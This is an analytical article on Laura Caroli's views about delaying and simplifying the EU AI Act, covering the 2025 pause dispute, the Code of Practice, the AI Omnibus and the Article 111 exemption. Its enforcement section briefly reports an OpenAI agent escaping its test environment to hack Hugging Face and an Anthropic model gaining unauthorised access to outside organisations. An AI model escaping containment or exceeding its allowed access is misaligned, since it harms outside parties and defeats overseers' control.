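# Laura Caroli on simplifying and delaying the EU AI Act

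## Caroli, the AI Act and the push to simplify EU digital law

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Companies, governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, began to discuss postponing or rewriting these obligations before most of them applied. This led to the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since summer 2026. Laura Caroli helped negotiate the original Act and has commented publicly on the campaign to change it.

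Caroli advised Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, for ten years. Benifei was one of the Act's co-rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament and negotiate on Parliament's behalf. Caroli co-led the talks at technical level, where staff work out the wording, according to her contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Laura Caroli*. She was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, by April 2025, when Miller (2025) reported her views on American state bills in *Concerns over 'Americanized' versions of EU AI law overblown, EU's Caroli says*. She was back in Brussels by December 2025, and Bracy introduces her as a former CSIS fellow in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*. *Inside the AI Act*, a podcast page from the Irish law firm William Fry, mistakenly calls her a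 co-rapporteur, but co-rapporteurs are elected members and she was on Benifei's staff.

### What the Act regulates, and from when

The Act sets different duties for different uses of AI. It bans some uses outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act originally banned eight uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the AI Omnibus added a ninth, covering systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material.

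The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of its role in a product that EU safety law already covers. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration, so a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The products covered by EU safety law include medical devices and robots. If the AI is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and the safety law requires an assessment by an independent body, the system always counts as high-risk. The product's maker must then comply with both laws.

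In both cases, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep documentation, make human oversight possible and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must show all this in a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a person to oversee it.

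Separate transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes aim to make clear that a machine is involved. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other applications, must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) are presumed to pose "systemic risks". Their providers must also test for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. The Act places no new obligations on most other AI systems.

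The original edition of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* spread the start dates over two and a half years:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited uses; general provisions, including AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems listed by use (Annex III); transparency duties; start of enforcement |
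| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

The AI Act itself sets these dates, in the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, so the Commission could not change them on its own. It had to propose an amendment, which both Parliament and the Council of national governments had to pass. The AI Omnibus has since moved both high-risk dates.

### How standards fill in the law

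The Act sets goals for high-risk systems but gives little detail on how to meet them. A company selling a recruitment tool must ensure that a human can oversee it, but the articles do not specify which controls would be enough or how to test them. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply those specifics.

The process starts with a request from the Commission. For the AI Act, it asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend but do not draft. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

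That last step gives the standard its legal force. A company that follows a referenced standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not conform. Companies can demonstrate compliance some other way, but with less certainty about the result. They cannot simply use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its aims differ from those of the Act's rules on quality management, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

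*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a July 2024 scholarly article, stresses that relying on such standards is unusual in EU digital law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the more recent laws on online platforms took a different approach. The AI Act adopted its methods from product safety law and therefore depends on standards bodies, which missed their August 2025 deadline.

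### Caroli's defence of the design in 2024

Caroli defended this system in April 2024, before the Act appeared in the Official Journal. Her article *Will the EU AI Act work?*, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, answers critics on two sides.

Defenders of fundamental rights objected that a system that helps decide who receives refugee status should not come under the kind of law that governs machinery. Caroli granted that "AI is not a toaster" and pointed to the protections negotiators had added for that reason. The final text had more prohibitions than the Commission's draft, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and a duty, which Parliament had pressed for, on some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

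Other critics thought the law too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Caroli replied that they underrated its flexibility. The Commission can update most of the annexes and the criteria for the most powerful general-purpose models without reopening the Act, and most of the practical detail is left to standards and guidelines. More prescriptive articles would have quickly become outdated. She also argued that because industry largely leads the writing of standards, the people who write them are more likely to know how to put a requirement into practice.

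This flexibility had a legal limit, because EU law does not let legislators give the Commission the power to change essential elements such as definitions and prohibitions. Caroli wrote that if those ever needed "targeted modifications", a "quick legislative procedure" could make them without another two years of negotiation. She therefore expected that the text might need amending, and that the amendments would be narrow and fast. It is fair to judge her later positions by that standard.

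Her case depends heavily on the standards, though. Leaving the detail to them makes a law adaptable only once they exist, and the article does not consider what companies should do if the legal deadline comes first. Industry leadership is also open to dispute. Caroli counted it as practical experience, but it can also look like companies helping to write the standards they will have to meet. Someone who complained to the European Ombudsman, which handles grievances about EU institutions, had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21.

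She was more confident about enforcement. Under the GDPR, cases against many large technology companies pile up in Ireland, where they have their European base. The AI Act instead makes market surveillance authorities responsible in the country where the infringement occurs, which should spread the work. She worried about expertise, because officials used to checking physical products would also need to understand AI and fundamental rights.

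Caroli was troubled by a different flaw, the Act's reliance on a system's "intended purpose". Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the use its provider intends for it. This works for a product with one use, such as a lift, but much less well for a general-purpose assistant, which an employer might use both to draft letters and to sift job applications. Caroli feared that providers could easily declare a purpose outside the high-risk list, leaving much of the responsibility with deployers who strayed from the instructions. She thought this could make most of the regulation impossible to implement, and wondered whether the law should have addressed the overall internal practices of companies and public authorities instead of one system at a time.

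This criticism is more radical than most in the later debate, and neither a later deadline nor lighter paperwork would address it. Even so, she judged that the Act's strengths outweighed its weaknesses, and said that only practice would show, two years later, whether it worked. Because the high-risk dates have moved, most of that test has not happened yet.

### The competitiveness agenda

The pressure to change the Act came from a wider argument about Europe's economy. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to examine how the EU could sustain its growth, according to the European Commission's page *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi (2024), in *The future of European competitiveness*, put the gap between EU and US economic output at 30% in 2023, up from slightly more than 15% in 2002, and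 attributed most of the difference in output per person to Europe's lower productivity. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Draghi saw the spread of AI as a chance for Europe to catch up.

The Draghi report treated regulation as one of several obstacles. It counted around 100 technology-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU, in a passage quoted in Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024). The report cited the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models above a set threshold as an example of rules that restrict business in advance to prevent possible harm. It also criticized unclear overlaps between the Act and the GDPR. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024), Draghi criticized those two laws most sharply.

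Companies had been subject to the GDPR since 2018, but none of the AI Act's obligations applied yet in September 2024, so the report could only predict what they would cost. In its discussion of the report, Lawfare cites a finding that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge, but that finding concerns regulation in general.

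The Commission made competitiveness a priority for its 2024–2029 term and in January 2025 presented a "competitiveness compass" based on Draghi's analysis. It then turned to omnibus laws, each of which amends several existing laws at once. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament, describes an early package that would excuse some mid-sized companies from keeping certain records under the GDPR. On 16 September 2025 the Commission asked for evidence for an omnibus on digital law. The same day, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Draghi now wanted the AI Act's high-risk rules paused. The Commission published its proposals on 19 November, one to amend the AI Act and another on data and privacy law.

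Officially, "simplification" meant only reducing the administrative cost of compliance "without compromising the objectives of the underlying rules", as the call for evidence put it. Marcelin points out that one company may have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and that each has its own deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities. Letting that company file one incident report instead of several would clearly fit the official definition, but removing a safeguard would not. Postponement is harder to classify because it delays both the cost and the protection without reducing the eventual paperwork. In its proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission used a looser phrase, promising "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly" implementation.

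Marcelin also doubts that simplification alone would do much for innovation, citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford observes that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, yet companies such as Google and Meta arose in the United States. This is a good argument against blaming regulation for Europe's original gap with the United States, but a weaker one against the claim that newer rules now make the gap harder to close. Draghi's report put completing the EU's single market first among the building blocks of its strategy, and cited an estimate that the remaining trade barriers cost around 10% of potential output. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the problem is due to regulation.

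On 28 August 2025, Caroli interviewed Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, the Commission department that helps implement the Act. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Caroli asked whether regulation is what really keeps Europe from leading in innovation, which she called "the eternal debate". Sioli said no and attributed Europe's delay mainly to fragmented markets, above all in capital and employment, which make it hard for a company to grow across 27 countries. As a result, she said, the largest online platforms grew up in the United States, and with them the cloud computing and data needed to train AI models. She added that Europe lacked technology clusters on the scale of Silicon Valley.

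Sioli later added that about 90 percent of the AI market fell outside the Act's rules, that research and development were exempt, and that the alternative to one European law might be 27 national ones. Sioli also cited more than 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, as a sign that investors were not deterred. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because public money would pay for part of each centre. Sioli was also not a neutral witness, since the job involved both promoting European AI and implementing the Act.

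Caroli thanked Sioli for the answer and moved on to examples from European industry, without agreeing or disagreeing with Sioli's diagnosis of fragmented markets. Caroli's 2024 article had argued that the Act could work, but it did not establish whether the Act would slow Europe's growth.

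## The 2025 call to pause the rules for general-purpose AI models

The first date to come under pressure was 2 August 2025, when the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models would begin. The AI Office had planned to publish the accompanying Code of Practice in early May, but providers were still waiting for it two months later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

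On 5 June CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that August was too soon while the Code and other guidelines were missing, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Later that month it openly called for a pause, as did the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who found the rules "confusing", according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. The article also cites an Amazon Web Services survey in which more than two-thirds of European businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. Amazon had an interest in the result, but the complaint was plausible because the guidance was unfinished.

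Other politicians resisted a pause. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, quoted the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, who thought reopening the text "way too soon" would drain public trust. Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office insisted the August deadline would stand. Bologa still thought the most likely outcome was a delay of 12 to 24 months to the rules for both models and high-risk systems.

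### The open letter of 3 July

On 3 July European business leaders published an open letter to von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The German technology site heise online counted 46 signatories that day in *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, and the copy on the initiative's website now lists 58. The signatories include senior executives of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens Energy, TotalEnergies and the French model developer Mistral, as well as representatives of several startup and AI associations.

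The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" for both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the model rules due in August 2025. They argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulation endangered European AI developers and other industries' ability to use AI at the scale global competition required. They said the delay would give companies time to prepare and the Commission time to simplify the rules, and that the decision to pause would send investors "a strong signal".

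Only one of these reasons, that the Code had not appeared, was specific to general-purpose models. Few of the signatories built such models. Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs did, but an airline or a supermarket chain mostly uses other companies' models. A pause would even have disadvantaged such companies, because the Act requires model providers to give documentation to businesses that build on their models.

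### The Commission's refusal

According to heise, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had been open to postponing parts of the Act, but only if the Code was not ready in time, and would decide by the end of August. But on 4 July the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and the Commission had to enforce them.

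This did not fully answer the letter, whose signatories had asked the Commission to propose an amendment. The Commission had the power to do that, and that November it did so for the high-risk dates. But the model rules were due to apply in four weeks, and Parliament and the Council were unlikely to pass an amendment in that time.

Regnier did say that signatories might not have to implement the Code until the end of 2025. When a reporter asked what it meant to implement a voluntary code, Regnier explained that the date by which signatories committed themselves was open to discussion. In practice, the Commission had settled the question of a pause only for general-purpose models. Regnier was less definite about high-risk systems. When reporters pointed out that Virkkunen had promised a decision on stopping the clock once it was clear when the technical standards would be ready, Regnier neither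 confirmed nor withdrew that promise.

Civil society groups opposed any delay or reopening of the Act in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), also from July. They said there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

### Caroli and Uuk's case against a pause

Caroli entered this dispute on 10 July with an article in Tech Policy Press, a few hours before the Commission published the Code. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) urged the Commission to "resist these delay tactics". Risto Uuk is head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The two disclosed that the institute had taken part in drafting the Code. Both signed the whole article, which does not show who contributed which arguments.

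Caroli and Uuk's central claim was that companies already had what they needed to comply. In a separate letter of 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors had complained that nobody can comply with rules that "don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that the Code was finished. On 3 July, its drafters had shown participants, including model providers, an overview of the final text. They also pointed out that the Code was not the law. The binding duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and a provider may meet them without following the Code.

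The second reply is legally correct but less convincing as practical advice, because Article 55 tells providers of very powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks without setting out how. Caroli had praised this division of labour in 2024, when she argued that short articles and detailed guidance made the Act adaptable. But if the detail is in the guidance, companies have a fair complaint when the guidance is late. An overview at a closing meeting was also no substitute for a published text, especially for companies outside the drafting process. Two further documents were still missing on 10 July. The Commission published its guidelines on who counts as a provider on 18 July and its template for summarising training content on 24 July. The Code was therefore "ready" by the evening of 10 July, but the full set of tools was ready only about a week before the deadline.

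Caroli and Uuk also considered the timeline reasonable because companies had known the August date since the Act's publication. They dated the publication to June 2024, but the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, as TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* notes. Companies still had more than a year's notice of the date, but much less notice of the details. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code arrived just three weeks before the duties began.

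The better argument for the timeline was that enforcement would be gentle in the first year. Caroli and Uuk expected the AI Office to give companies that signed the Code time to put it into practice. Companies that did not sign would have to show how they complied, in "a dialogue, before it becomes an investigation". Fines were possible only from August 2026, and only for clear violations. That delay answers much of the complaint about the three weeks, since no company risked a fine as soon as they ended. It also means that starting on time achieved less than the word "obligations" suggests.

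Caroli and Uuk argued that the rules mostly described existing practice. The strictest requirements applied only to the handful of companies whose models pose systemic risk. Many of these companies had signed the voluntary safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Caroli and Uuk reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged in Paris that the Code largely matched industry best practice. They conceded that the published frameworks were weaker on transparency and copyright, but thought any provider could meet those duties and that the willingness to do so seemed to be missing.

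This is good evidence about the largest developers but thin evidence about everyone else. The Forum was also commenting on a draft, five months before the final text. And a company that does something voluntarily may still object to a legal duty to do it, because it can no longer change its mind and a regulator can ask for proof. CCIA Europe still called the finished Code a disproportionate burden. Caroli and Uuk's partial answer was that the drafters had already weakened the text considerably and had held workshops for model providers alone, a privilege civil society did not get. That shows industry had a hearing but does not settle whether the remaining burden was proportionate.

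They were sharper about the critics' motives, writing that some of the criticism had moved "into the realm of propaganda". Their example was Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who signed the July letter three months after saying publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem. Mensch can fairly be accused of inconsistency, but the letter's complaint about the missing Code was accurate when he signed it.

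Their claim about public opinion had the weakest support. They wrote that large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to go ahead as planned, but did not name the pollster. Their description fits a YouGov survey of about 6,500 people in those countries, conducted in June 2025 for the campaign groups People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe. According to People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025), about two-thirds of respondents wanted Europe to enforce its laws on Big Tech companies even if that damaged relations with President Trump, and 13 to 14% did not.

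YouGov also asked whether enforcement was too relaxed, and the campaign groups reported that 47% in Germany, 42% in France and 38% in Spain thought so. Corlin (2025), in *New polls shows Europeans want tougher EU enforcement on Big Tech*, gives higher figures of 59%, 63% and 49%. The two sets would agree if the second left out people with no opinion. Neither account reports a question about the AI Act or its timetable, and Corlin relates the survey to the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. If this was the poll Caroli and Uuk had in mind, they overstated what it showed.

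In a more relevant survey from autumn 2025, majorities of 55 to 73% in seven EU countries said that effective regulation of AI mattered more than encouraging its development, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly*. But the July dispute was about whether companies were ready for the law, and people can want a law without knowing that.

Caroli and Uuk also warned that delay would deter investment and penalise companies that had prepared early. The second point is hard to dispute, but they offered no more evidence for the first than the business leaders had for the opposite prediction.

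Caroli and Uuk defended only the rules for general-purpose AI models in the article. They mentioned that the July letter also sought a pause for high-risk systems, but they did not argue against that request. Their reasons would not have applied to it, since the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished and the first high-risk date was still a year away. They also accepted that the Act would undergo "simplification efforts by the European Commission". The article therefore doesn't show whether Caroli opposed or supported a high-risk delay in July 2025.

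### Who signed the Code

The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and greater legal clarity, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. The Commission would mainly check whether signatories followed the Code.

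Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Mistral did so within weeks of asking for a two-year pause. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission later said that most of the relevant providers had joined. This supports Caroli and Uuk's view that the leading developers could accept the Code, although a company might also sign an imperfect code to stay on good terms with its regulator.

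The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned. For models already on the market by then, the original Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply, so "no grace period" was never quite accurate. Regnier mentioned this later deadline to Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not compel anyone. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it still treats these as its first tool. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the Office "very cooperative" in this period, as Caroli and Uuk had predicted.

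Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require providers to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

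Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Under the two-year pause the business leaders wanted, the duties behind those requests would not have begun until August 2027. This is the best argument for Caroli's position, though neither she nor Uuk could have known it at the time.

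It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption applies to testing, because the models were not yet on the market. But the Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release. That duty alone does not make an accident during testing a violation.

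Regnier nevertheless said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. That was an exaggeration, because the high-risk rules had been postponed and the reported action against model providers had not gone beyond requests for information. The Office is also small for the task. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

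## The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems

The business leaders who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 did not get a pause for general-purpose models, but they later got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems. The case for delaying the high-risk rules was stronger because no harmonised standard for them had legal effect on 2 August 2026, when the first of those rules were due to start. Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had a finished Code of Practice three weeks before their duties began.

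The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to Marcelin.

In theory companies could comply without the standards, though with less legal certainty. The maker of a hiring tool assesses its own system, so it could have chosen its own methods and documented them. But makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, known as common specifications. Otherwise an independent body must do the assessment, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that approve such bodies. The AI Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites the delays to the standards and to these authorities as reasons for the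 new dates.

### The argument over a pause

At a meeting of national ministers on 5 June 2025, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She also complained that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. According to IAPP, the ministers disagreed about how far to go. The Czech deputy industry minister wanted to postpone everything not yet in force by two years. Spain's digital minister supported simplification but not deregulation, and spoke of "synchronizing our clocks" instead of stopping them.

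Mario Draghi made a broader argument in a September 2025 speech, a year after his competitiveness report. He said the Act's first rules had caused few complications, but the high-risk stage should wait until its drawbacks were better understood. Denmark, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2025, also favoured a pause.

Virkkunen's condition was easy to check, since the standards would either be ready or not. Draghi's was much vaguer. It set no end point for the pause, and waiting does little to reveal the drawbacks of rules that nobody has had to follow yet.

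One opponent of a pause was Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, the committee drafting the missing standards. He and Kai Zenner, who ran Axel Voss's office in Parliament, argued in *Don't abandon our values* that a significant delay without a compelling reason would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI companies. They also objected to giving way to the US government, which had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcement. They wanted the Commission to help smaller companies instead, with a single package of legal guidance, flowcharts and checklists.

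Yet they conceded that "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". This put them closer to Virkkunen than their title suggests, and their main disagreement with her was over the delay's length and purpose. Zenner also told IAPP that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. If they were right, the delay partly corrected a mistake in the original timetable, which Caroli had helped to negotiate.

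### From a conditional start to fixed dates

In its proposal of 19 November 2025, the Commission tied the start of the rules to its own decision that companies had enough support, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. The rules would start six months after that decision for the sensitive uses in Annex III and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. Without a decision, the rules would start anyway on a fixed final date.

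Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only the latest dates. They also shortened a separate grace period for watermarking, the duty to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them.

| Rules | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after support is ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
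| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after support is ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

Fixed dates are easier to plan around. Under the Commission's version, a company would not have known when the decision would come, and might then have had only six months to prepare. The legislators fixed the start at the latest dates the Commission's version allowed, which ruled out an earlier start. Neither version protects companies if the standards are still missing when those dates arrive.

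The amendment had to take effect by 2 August 2026, or the original high-risk rules would have started to apply. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal early on 7 May, about a week after an earlier round had ended in deadlock over industrial products. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Both signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

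### Caroli on the old deadline

The day after the deal, Caroli (2026) wrote in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the high-risk requirements had been about to take effect before the standards were finished, "a situation widely deemed unworkable for industry".

That sentence reports a common opinion without endorsing it. But Caroli went on to call the process "a qualified success", in part because the negotiators had replaced the August deadline in time. It would be odd to say that about a delay she opposed, so she had at least accepted it by May 2026.

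Accepting this delay does not contradict her July 2025 argument against a pause for general-purpose models, which relied on the guidance being ready. The postponement took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which roughly fits what she expected in 2024, when she wrote that targeted changes to the Act could be made through a quick procedure.

### Systems sold before the rules start

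Caroli had been more critical a month earlier. She told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system a company put on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially altered it after that date.

The reason is Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems first sold or put into use before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The original wording, in *Article 111, EU AI Act*, set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus changed it to the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply, so postponing the rules also postponed the cut-off.

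Suppose a company first sells a tool for ranking job applicants in March 2027. Under the original dates, the high-risk rules would already have applied for seven months, so the company would have had to meet them and complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool. Under the new dates, the rules start nine months later, in December 2027. The company can sell the tool without doing either, and can continue to do so after the rules start.

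The exemption also covers the employer who uses the tool, because Article 111 refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers. The high-risk rules would therefore not require the employer to assign someone to oversee the tool. The Act's outright bans, the GDPR and laws against discrimination would still apply, but they do not require the same checks before a sale.

#### What counts as a change

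The exemption ends if the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design, and the maker must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. A recital to the original Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) treats "significant changes" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", a term the Act defines, so Caroli's paraphrase was fair.

The definition is awkward to apply here because it depends partly on whether the provider planned for the change in the system's initial conformity assessment, and an exempt hiring tool never had one. Fixing a minor bug would presumably not count, but turning a tool that ranks CVs into one that scores video interviews probably would. The answer is less clear when a company replaces the underlying AI model but keeps the tool's interface and purpose.

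#### Later copies

The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital to the final law that once a company has lawfully sold one unit, other units of the same "type and model" are also exempt as long as the design remains unchanged. The exemption depends on the date of the first sale, so an employer who buys the March 2027 tool in 2029 would get an exempt system.

This departs from the usual approach in EU product law, which treats each unit as placed on the market separately. A manufacturer normally can't keep making an old model under old rules just because it sold the first unit before the new rules applied. The "type and model" rule appears only in the recital, though, and recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

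#### Public authorities

Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. In a passage that does not quote Caroli, Soares mistakenly gives this deadline as 31 December 2030. Springlex's *Article 111* shows that the December date applies to AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border databases.

The AI Omnibus did not change the 2030 deadline. Because the high-risk rules now start later, an authority can use an exempt Annex III system for at most two years and eight months after they start, down from four years. The deadline covers only systems "intended" for public authorities, so there could still be disputes over a hiring tool made for private employers that a ministry also buys. Caroli criticised a similar weakness in 2024, when she objected to how much the Act depends on a provider's stated purpose.

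### How much the delay adds

Caroli's warning is accurate about the final law, but the delay causes only part of the problem. The original Act also exempted hiring tools first sold before August 2026, and tools first sold after 2 December 2027 must comply under either version. The delay extends the exemption to tools first sold in the sixteen months between those dates.

The effect is larger for AI systems in regulated products. The original Act set the same August 2026 cut-off for exempting these systems, even though their rules were not due to apply until August 2027. On the most natural reading of the new text, the cut-off is now August 2028, so it has moved by two years while the rules have moved by one.

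Two of Soares's other interviewees feared that companies would rush to use the extra time. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and said it gave companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply. The incentive is real, but Soares reports no company that had brought a launch forward. The original deadline had created the same incentive to launch before August 2026.

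Vranken's prediction also depends on how often companies redesign their systems, and Soares gives no figures for that. A simple scoring model might run for years with minor adjustments. A hiring tool built on a large language model is likely to change sooner, because AI developers retire old models and their customers have to move to new ones. If authorities treat such a replacement as a significant change, many tools sold in 2027 could come under the Act within a few years. Few systems would then stay exempt "indefinitely", although the law would allow it. However, the exemption gives companies a reason to leave a design alone, even when a redesign would make the tool fairer or more accurate.

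The legislators could have postponed the rules without widening the exemption. If they had left the cut-off at 2 August 2026, the hiring tool from March 2027 would not have been exempt, and its maker would have had until December 2027 to make it comply. The original Act appears to have treated products sold between August 2026 and August 2027 the same way.

Another option was to set a final deadline for older systems to comply. Article 111 already sets one for public authorities, the EU's large IT systems and general-purpose models, and the AI Omnibus added one for watermarking. High-risk systems in private use are the only group in the article without one. A deadline would have required some companies to rework or withdraw tools that they designed before any standards existed, but they would have known about it from July 2026, well before the rules began.

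Caroli could therefore accept the delay and still criticise its effect on older systems without contradicting herself. Her verdict on the deal is harder to reconcile with her warning, because it omits the exemption. She wrote in May that AI systems touching on fundamental rights "will need to comply by December 2, 2027". By her own account in April, a hiring system sold before that date and left unchanged will not need to.

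### The standards in late 2026

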